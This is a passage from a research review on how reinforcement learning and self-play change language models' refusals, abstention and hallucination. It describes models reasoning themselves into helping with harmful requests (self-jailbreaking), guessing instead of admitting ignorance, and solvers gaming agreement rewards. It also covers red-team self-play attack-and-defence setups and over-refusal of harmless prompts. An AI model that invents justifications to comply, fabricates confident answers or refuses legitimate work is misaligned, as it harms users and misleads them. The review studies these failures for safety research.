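Ordinary forgetting could explain the whole result. As Shao and colleagues acknowledge, earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even when people choose the data. The Absolute Zero models also began as base models, which have had little training in refusing, and the coding models already did not refuse about two-thirds of the requests for malicious code. Weakly trained refusals may be easier to lose, although AgentGen's starting model had been through instruction training and still became less safe.

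A better experiment would start with one safety-trained model and train three copies using the same algorithm and the same number of updates:

- The first copy would write its own tasks as it learned.
- The second would train on the first copy's tasks, in the same order, without writing any.
- The third would train on human-written programming tasks that it solved about as often.

If all three copies lost refusals equally, ordinary forgetting could explain the decline. A larger loss in the first two would suggest that the content of the self-made tasks contributes, and a larger loss in the first alone would suggest that the process of writing them does. Mixing some harmful requests into a fourth copy's tasks would show how much their absence contributes to the loss. None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison, but two of them report results for models trained to reason on material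 that people selected.

### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested models before and after reasoning training on harmless mathematics, science or programming problems. They used 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the model's safeguards. The attack success rate rose from below 5% to between 60% and 95%.

In many cases the models' own reasoning led them to help. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Others decided that a question was hypothetical or meant for a story. Such reasoning appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. Common phrases in this reasoning, such as "maybe the user", did not appear in the training data of s1.1,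 one of the models that showed the behaviour.

When asked directly, the models still classified 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe. Yong and Bach examined patterns of activity inside one model associated with compliance and with perceiving harm. Reasoning training had made the model more compliant, and the activity associated with perceiving harm weakened as the model generated a justification for complying. Strengthening that activity after the justification could bring refusals back.

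A small amount of safety data prevented the problem. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the roughly 1,000 examples ordinarily used to train a 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model. The model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. The requirement was therefore easy for the model to meet, but the ordinary training set had left it out.

Shao and colleagues had less success when they tried to restore safety after training. They used DPO to train one Absolute Zero model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Its HarmBench safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. Adding safety examples during training may work better than adding them later, but the two experiments also differ in starting model, training method and benchmark.

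### Evidence that reinforcement learning preserves refusals

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about reinforcement learning with checkable answers. They used five sets of harmful prompts to test models before and after training on human-written mathematics or programming problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers across all 1,418 prompts.

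| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, programming | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 |
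| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by almost 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. Harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, hardly changed after reinforcement learning and rose by 0.83 after fine-tuning.

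The contrast between the two methods is convincing and agrees with the experiment by Shao and colleagues, in which both methods used the same self-made tasks. The claim that reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged is weaker. The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most of the harmful requests even before training. In the other four runs, harmful answers became slightly more common. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest prompt set (1,000 prompts), an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

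Both studies started from Qwen2.5-7B. Its harmful answers rose by 2.6 points after reinforcement learning on human-written mathematics problems, and its unsafe responses on HarmBench rose by 4.5 points after Absolute Zero. The comparison is rough because the prompts, subjects and length of training all differed, but it gives little reason to think that writing its own tasks made the model much less safe than training on human-written ones did.

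Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Training includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the probability of each line of reasoning r is proportional to

p(r) × exp(g(r)/β),

where p(r) is its original probability and g(r) is its chance of success. If success and safety are statistically independent, this reweighting leaves the average safety of the answers unchanged.

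The argument treats each prompt separately, as though the model could change its answers to mathematics problems without affecting anything else. In a real network, the same parameters handle both mathematics and harmful requests, and this overlap causes forgetting. Cho and colleagues also give a limit on how far safety can shift when independence fails, but it is loose in practice. They used values of β of 0.001 or less, so the optimal model would almost always produce a successful line of reasoning. If half of the original lines succeed, the formula allows the safe rate to change by up to 100 percentage points.

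Yong and Bach found high attack success rates even in some models trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the method does not guarantee low rates. Part of the disagreement probably comes from measurement, because Yong and Bach set a low threshold for harm (2 on a scale from 1 to 5) and used different prompts and judges.

Reinforcement learning can also improve safety if the reward covers it. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning aimed at safety produced the highest safety scores of the methods it compared. After this training, the model scored 49.7% on a difficult science test, compared with 49.2% before training and 47.5% after supervised fine-tuning for safety.

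### What the filter controls and what the reward controls

A self-play system could include harmful requests among its tasks, but it would need a filter that admits them and a reward that recognises a proper refusal. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two parts in a system modelled on Absolute Zero, but measured only accuracy, not safety.

Their filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The solver is rewarded either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its other answers. In the second case, if 12 of 16 attempts give the same answer, each of those 12 gets a reward of 0.75, even if the answer is wrong. The proposer gets a larger reward for harder tasks, with difficulty measured against either Python's output or the answer the proposer gave as correct.

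Pu and colleagues tried seven combinations on Python programs and on a toy language in which every valid program has exactly one output. The starting model solved about 14% of the Python test problems and 53% of the toy ones.

| Filter | Proposer measures difficulty against | Solver earns reward for | Python accuracy (%) | Toy language accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Python's output | correct output | 71 | 61 |
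| On | Python's output | agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | its own claim | agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Python's output | correct output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | its own claim | correct output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Python's output | agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | its own claim | agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

(In the toy language, its own interpreter takes the place of Python.)

The solver learned under either reward when the filter was on, but without the filter, accuracy on Python collapsed in every version, for a different reason under each reward. A solver rewarded for agreement can get the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. A solver rewarded for correct output can't do this, but its training tasks fill up with programs whose output changes from one run to the next, so there is no stable answer to learn. The toy language has no such programs, so the accuracy of the solver rewarded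 for correct output did not collapse there without a filter.

Better tasks could even speed up the collapse. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its answers and the filter was off, a proposer that checked difficulty against Python's output wrote cleaner programs. The solver's answers agreed more easily on these programs, and it settled on wrong answers sooner.

Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the faulty tasks through, using the agreement reward. At 5%, accuracy on new problems hardly changed, although the solver's reward had already begun to track correctness less closely. At 20%, accuracy was still 65%, but at 40% it was 0.4%. Even at 40%, the average score across several kinds of test was slightly higher than the starting model's, so it did not reveal the complete loss of one skill.

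The same division applies to refusals. Absolute Zero's filter excludes any request without an output that Python can check, so a harmful request can't enter training however the solver's reward is set. Letting harmful requests in would not be enough to preserve refusals if the solver were rewarded for agreement among its attempts, because that would strengthen whichever response was already more common. Refusing a harmful request would earn more than complying if 12 of 16 attempts refused, but less if only five refused and the others gave much the same harmful answer.

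With a reliable check on refusals, Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer could help to preserve them. If the solver refused a harmful request 99.4% of the time, the proposer's average reward for that request would be only 0.006 over eight attempts. If the refusal rate fell to 54.4%, as it did for the coding agent with a memory, the average reward would rise to 0.45, which would train the proposer to write more requests like it. The check would also have to penalise over-refusal, or the solver could succeed by refusing everything.

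## Admitting that a question cannot be answered

Absolute Zero's checker counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and so does the usual reward in mathematics training. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, says benchmarks have the same problem, because models and the companies that train them have an incentive to attempt every question if wrong answers carry no penalty.

### Why guessing grows

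Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for a hard problem. One is right, three are wrong and four are "I don't know". The right answer has an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven have −0.38 each. GRPO therefore penalizes an honest "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. The four attempts have a combined advantage of about +1.5 and the four abstentions about −1.5, so the update makes the model more likely to attempt the problem.

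More generally, if the model attempts a problem with probability a and its attempts succeed with probability q, its average reward is

a × q.

Attempting to answer more often raises the expected reward if an attempt has any chance of being rewarded, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The reward therefore never favours abstaining.

The training problems all have answers, but the habit of always attempting one can carry over to questions that have none. Similarly, training a model on harmless tasks can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

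### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how far the habit carries over. A hallucination is a confident, made-up answer, and the "tax" is the drop in the model's tendency to refuse unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on DeepScaleR, a set of 40,307 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, with one attempt per problem. They added an instruction to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

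OpenAI's model o3-mini created the unanswerable problems by rewriting problems from DeepScaleR. It could delete a necessary condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. In one of the examples given to o3-mini, a girl's parents pledge $10 for the first kilometre of a charity run and double the amount for each kilometre after that. The rewritten version leaves out the length of the race. The model could also decline to rewrite a problem that didn't suit any of these changes.

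Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples and judged about 87% of o3-mini's rewrites to be correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. They agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.52), which shows how hard it can be to tell whether a competition problem has an answer. If the 87% holds for the training data, a set of 4,000 rewritten problems would contain about 520 faulty ones, some of which might reward the model for refusing a solvable problem.

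Even before training, the models rarely refused unanswerable questions, with average refusal rates between 0% and 20% across three tests. Training on ordinary problems lowered the rates further. On UMWP, a set of human-labelled unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three tests, 11 of the 12 refusal rates after training were below 10%.

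### Making a tenth of the problems unanswerable

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. Refusing a solvable problem still earned nothing. The table compares the results, in per cent, of ordinary training and the 10% mixture. The first three rows show refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the rest show accuracy on answerable ones.

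| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP (word problems) | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| SelfAware (factual questions) | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| Rewritten competition problems | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
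| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC 2023 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

For three of the models, the requirement had mostly been missing from training rather than too hard to learn. The refusals extended to factual questions, even though all the unanswerable training problems were mathematical.

Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by up to 10 points on a single test. These losses may not come entirely from refusing solvable problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had the largest loss, on AMC 2023, but had hardly learned to refuse mathematics problems. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so some of the change may be noise.

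The near-perfect results on SelfAware call for similar caution. The version used here contains only unanswerable questions, and none of the five accuracy tests covers ordinary factual questions. A model that had started refusing most factual questions would score just as well.

### The model that did not learn

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B refused 4% of the UMWP questions after training with the 10% mixture. It may have said "I don't know" too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce that answer, since a model is rewarded only for behaviour it tries. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

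The model's refusal rate before training doesn't settle the matter. Its average across the three tests was in the 0–20% range, like the other models', but its rate on mathematics could still have been near zero. After ordinary training, it refused 16% of factual questions, more than any other model, and no mathematical ones. This fits the explanation, but Llama also refused no mathematical questions after ordinary training and still learned from the mixture.

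The model did learn to refuse unanswerable problems when they made up 30% of the training mixture. Its average refusal rate on the three tests rose to about 90%, and its accuracy on solvable problems held steady. Training lasted 200 steps, with 1,024 attempts per step. If the model initially refused one problem in 1,000 and that rate did not change, it would earn about 20 rewards for refusing over the whole run with the 10% mixture and about 61 with the 30% mixture.

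The mixture also affects how the reward for refusing compares with the reward for answering. Suppose a model solves half of the answerable problems but can't yet tell which problems are unanswerable. With the 10% mixture, its average reward would be 0.45 if it always answered and 0.10 if it always refused. With the 30% mixture, the figures are 0.35 and 0.30, so there is much less pressure to answer everything while the model learns to recognize the unanswerable problems. Counting refusals during training, or showing the model a few examples of refusing beforehand, would help separate the two explanations.

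*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for the first explanation. Before training, their small model, Granite-3.3-2B, answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of MATH problems. At that rate, about one in 420 groups of eight rollouts would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning with a separate reward value for abstaining, the rate was 0%, which they attribute to insufficient exploration.

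### Choosing a reward for abstaining

Jha and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value r for "I don't know". An attempt that succeeds with probability q earns 2q − 1 on average, so abstaining pays when

q < (1 + r) / 2.

The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

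| r | Abstaining pays when q is below | Granite-3.3-2B (right / wrong / abstained) | Qwen3-4B (right / wrong / abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, which explains why neither model abstained at r = −0.5. At r = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. Qwen3-4B's rate of wrong answers was 17 percentage points lower than before training, but so was its rate of right answers. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

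To get Granite to abstain on MATH, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems. But it solved only 35%, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone, while wrong answers fell only from 34% to 26%. When it answered, it was right 57% of the time, down from 66%, so the examples had not taught it which problems to abstain on.

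Choosing the examples more carefully did not help. In another version, Jha and colleagues used "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model had got wrong. The model trained on these examples abstained on 44% of the MATH problems and solved only 21%. They suspect it could not recover because too many of the examples, about 60%, were abstentions.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that a fixed reward sets the same threshold for every question. With r = 0, for instance, the threshold is always 50%. They keep that reward but change the advantage of each abstention by

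1 − 2p̂,

where p̂ is the share of the attempts in the group that were right. If one attempt is right, five are wrong and two rollouts abstain, each abstention's advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37. If five are right and one is wrong, it falls from −0.71 to −1.37.

The adjustment does not change the advantages of right and wrong answers. When Pan and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining instead, this shifted the group's average reward, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points. The gains from their method were small. It beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions, and average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result came from one training run. The method also requires the model to abstain occasionally, because it only adjusts abstentions that appear in the group.

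### When penalties silence known answers

Rewarding abstention can also make a model stop answering questions it knows. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An ideal decision-maker would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5.

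A model in training may behave differently because its tendency to answer is partly shared across questions. If answering everything loses points on average, wrong answers to hard questions can make the model less likely to answer easy ones too. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point, doesn't prevent this. The effects of the reward and the penalty are both proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering, so both fade as a approaches zero.

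Che and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 500 factual questions that it got right at least 94% of the time when made to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps. They chose a mixture of questions in which answering every one would lose points, so other training sets may not cause a collapse.

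GRPO adds a distortion similar to the safety weight of ten that had no effect. If one rollout in eight answers and the rest abstain, a wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, and a right answer has one of +2.65. When answers are this rare, training therefore favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, regardless of the penalty. The model learns to guess on questions where the developers wanted it to abstain.

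Their solution is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, c, between 0 and 1. Developers then apply the threshold only when people use the model. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)².

Used alone, the confidence part of the reward could reward the model for getting worse. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence earns 1. Under the full reward with α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the first model averages 1.39 and the second still earns 1.

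Every rollout includes a confidence report, so training doesn't depend on the model happening to output "I don't know". In the smaller model, the share of well-known questions that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal activity rather than its words, and tested only short factual questions.

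### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A bare "I don't know" doesn't help the user much when a question lacks a necessary fact. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model for also identifying what is missing. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 worked examples, including some in which the response abstains and explains why. They then trained it with GRPO on a mixture of problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable ones from the set that Shi and colleagues had created.

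On an unanswerable problem, abstaining scores 0.3, and a small judge model adds 0.7 if the explanation matches a reference. On an answerable problem, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. Responses to both kinds of problem also score a point for the correct format. The table shows the results, in per cent, on a test of about 2,900 questions.

| Version | Accuracy on answerable questions | Wrongly abstained | Rightly abstained | Rightly abstained and explained why |
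|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Without supervised examples | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Without unanswerable problems | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Without the reward for explaining | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Without the penalty for wrongly abstaining | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |

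Liang and colleagues emphasise that Abstain-R1 is more accurate than the original model. But the version trained without unanswerable problems was 10 points more accurate than Abstain-R1. It also almost never abstained on answerable questions, whereas Abstain-R1 did so on one in five.

The version trained without supervised examples supports the idea that a behaviour must occur often enough for a reward to strengthen it. The original model abstained on 9.4% of the unanswerable questions, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 65.1%. The rate of correct explanations rose only from 0.6% to 8.5%. The supervised examples accounted for most of the improvement in explanations.

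This reward teaches a model to recognise missing information, which is different from recognising its own limits. On a problem that has an answer but is too hard for the model, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so the incentive to guess is even stronger than in ordinary mathematics training.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

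wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

In late 2026, the lowest rates on the benchmark were about 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

A model with a low rate isn't necessarily more accurate. The small LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, one of the lowest. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

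The rate can improve without a loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. (In October the firm removed some easy questions from the benchmark, so these two figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones above.)

These rates don't show how the companies trained their models. A low rate could come from a reward for abstaining, supervised examples, a confidence threshold applied after training, or something else. The benchmark tests recall, so it doesn't measure whether a model would notice that a mathematics problem is missing a condition needed to solve it.

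## Self-play and hard-example selection aimed at safety

In the experiments on unanswerable questions, researchers chose what share of training problems to make unanswerable. Other methods choose safety examples based on the model's failures. This concentrates training on weak points, but it can also teach the model to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### One model as attacker and defender

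Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single language model to play both sides of a safety game. Each round of their system, Self-RedTeam, has four steps:

1. As attacker, the model receives a seed prompt, which is either a harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it.
2. It rewrites the prompt to provoke the wrong response.
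3. As defender, the same model answers the rewritten prompt.
4. A separate judge model labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

The defender receives one reward for an answer that isn't harmful and another for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. The attacker receives the opposite of both rewards, plus a bonus for keeping the intent of the seed prompt. Half of the seed prompts are harmless, because a defender that faced only harmful prompts could win by refusing everything.

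Liu and colleagues prove that no prompt can elicit a harmful answer once the game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. A refusal scores zero, so the defender can always get at least zero by refusing. If some prompt led to a lower score, the attacker would switch to it, and the game would not be at equilibrium. Real training may never reach equilibrium, as KataGo's losses to a weak attacker showed. The proof also counts an answer as harmful only if the reward model scores it below zero.

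The table compares self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The last column gives the win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following.

| Training | Attack success rate (%) | Harmless look-alikes answered (%) | General win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
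| Self-play | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary examples | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

About half as many attacks succeeded after self-play as after training on fixed attacks, but both methods made the model much worse at general requests. Liu and colleagues fixed this by also training the model on its original answers to ordinary prompts. With self-play, the fix undid 10 points of the safety gain. Across 11 safety measures, the self-play model with this fix was still 17% better, in relative terms, than the fixed-attack model with the same fix.

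The defender trained on fixed attacks soon handled nearly all of them but did less well on unfamiliar ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became repetitive, using one tactic in 86% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

The drop in harmless requests answered after self-play varied between models. Before self-play, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 98.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and afterwards it answered 93.6%. In a version without private reasoning before each move, it answered only 52.8%. A Llama model whose safety training had been removed went from 99.2% to 80.6%, while the attack success rate against it fell from 99.1% to 24.0%.

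Self-RedTeam trains models on single exchanges, and its gains were smaller against attacks spread over several turns. On three Qwen models, the success rate of these attacks fell from 76–88% to 62–80%.

### Revisiting past failures

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety Self-Play (SSP), which also uses one model as both attacker and defender. A judge scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful goal). The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4, and the attacker's is 1 minus the defender's.

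SSP stores the cases in which either role earned a low reward and mixes them into later training. It chooses which to replay by the priority

(1 − r) + c × √(ln N / (n + 1)),

where r is the latest reward on the case, n is how often training has replayed it, N is the number of stored cases for that role, and c is a constant. The first term favours failures and the second favours cases that training has rarely revisited.

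Suppose N = 1,000 and c = 0.5. A prompt that the defender still fails completely after 24 replays has a priority of 1.26. A prompt with a reward of 0.5 that training has never replayed has a priority of 1.81, so it goes first. After three replays without improvement, its priority would drop to 1.16, and the prompt that the defender fails completely would go first. AlphaStar's prioritised sampling of opponents has no such term for neglected cases.

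After each replay, SSP scores the case again and removes it if the reward has reached a threshold. A removed prompt would return only if the attacker wrote it again, even if the model later began to fail on it.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models against six kinds of attack. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) for the full system and for versions with one part removed.

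| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.7 | 68.4 | 74.9 |
| SSP without a shared model for both roles | 6.2 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| SSP without replay | 5.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| SSP with replay but not the priority rule | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Full SSP | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the improvement came without replay. Replay and the priority rule together removed another one to three points, and the rule itself made little difference for Mistral.

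SSP's gain over training on fixed attacks is harder to judge than Self-RedTeam's, because SSP was compared with other defences and not with a version of itself trained on a fixed set. On Qwen2.5-7B, CircuitBreakers, which trains on a fixed collection of harmful examples, averaged 8.0%. ACE-Safety, which like SSP trains an attacker and a defender together, averaged 3.5%.

General ability declined in all three models. Wang and colleagues gave each model six tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and all 18 scores fell, by 4.9 points on average. The largest drop was on GSM8K, where Llama3-8B fell from 84.5% to 75.3%.

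The trained models also refused 24% to 25% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Four other defences had higher rates (28% to 36%), but without the rate before training, it is unclear how much SSP increased over-refusal. All of SSP's training goals are harmful, so a defender that refused everything would earn the full reward. Self-RedTeam also uses harmless seeds, so refusing everything would not earn the full reward there.

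### Training on the prompts a model fails most often

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) use the model's failures to select prompts from an existing collection. They took 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and sampled 64 answers to each from two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Three judge models classified every answer, and a prompt's hardness is the share of its answers that at least two judges classified as harmful.

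Gupta and colleagues dropped the roughly half of prompts that never produced a harmful answer. They also dropped the prompts that produced a harmful answer all 64 times, because there was no safe answer to copy. There were only five of these for the larger model and eight for the smaller one, so dropping them made little difference here, but they were the prompts on which the models were least safe.

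For each remaining prompt, they picked one of the model's own safe answers at random. They fine-tuned the model on the hardest half of the prompts, from hardest to easiest. For comparison, they trained other copies on a random half or on ordinary harmless prompts. In two further versions, they alternated harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes, each paired with a helpful answer from the model.

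The table gives the results as percentages. "Attacks" is the attack success rate on new WildJailbreak prompts. The other columns give refusal rates on harmless prompts, where lower is better.

| Training | 8B: attacks | 8B: look-alikes refused | 8B: plain prompts refused | 3B: attacks | 3B: look-alikes refused | 3B: plain prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
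| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Training on harmful prompts alone cut successful attacks to between 1% and 3%, but the models refused most of the harmless look-alikes. Across both sets of look-alikes, refusals rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Training on the random half of the prompts raised refusals nearly as much as training on the hardest half, so the emphasis on hard prompts was not the main cause. Nearly every training example paired a disguised request with a safe answer, usually a refusal, and the models learned to refuse anything that looked similar.

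Mixing in look-alikes lowered their refusal rates on harmless prompts to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, but raised the attack success rate by two to six percentage points. Every mixed version still refused more harmless prompts than the original model. On a second set of attacks, which was run on the larger model trained on the random half and look-alikes, attacks succeeded slightly more often than before any training (4.4% against 3.2%).

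The choice between the hardest half and the random half mattered more once the look-alikes were included. Compared with the random half, the hardest half reduced successful attacks by about three percentage points on both models, but increased refusals of look-alikes by 11 to 19 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier harmful prompts in the random half may help a model make finer distinctions.

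Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many suspicious-looking requests are harmful. Suppose 100 in 10,000 are. For the larger model, choosing the hardest half would prevent about three harmful answers and cause about 1,900 more refusals of harmless requests. That might be acceptable if the three answers could help someone kill many people, but the hardness score doesn't measure how harmful an answer is. It is based only on how often a prompt succeeds, so a prompt that rarely gets a very dangerous answer ranks below one that often gets a mildly harmful one.

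The training on ordinary prompts also weakened refusals, as Absolute Zero did. It raised the success rate of plainly harmful requests from 1.1% to 6.8% on the larger model and from 8.0% to 10.6% on the smaller one. These results come from one model family and a single random seed.

### How easy-to-hard training fits with a preference for hard examples

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) got good results from the opposite order in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. Their method, Staged-Competence, uses DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The model first answers each prompt, and the method treats a pair as easier the more closely the model's answer resembles the safe answer rather than the unsafe one.

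Training then has three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. DPO limits how far a model moves from a reference copy. Staged-Competence replaces that copy with the current model after each stage so that the model can keep moving.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, all of which had had their safety training removed. They measured how often the models responded harmfully to three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data.

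| Training | Harmful responses, average (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 23.5 |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3 |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1 |
| One stage, gradually admitting harder pairs | 13.9 |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9 |

The average success rate of five kinds of attack fell from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were slightly lower than after standard DPO, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. In a single-run comparison, the advantage against attacks grew with model size, from 1.6 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters to 29 with 8 billion.

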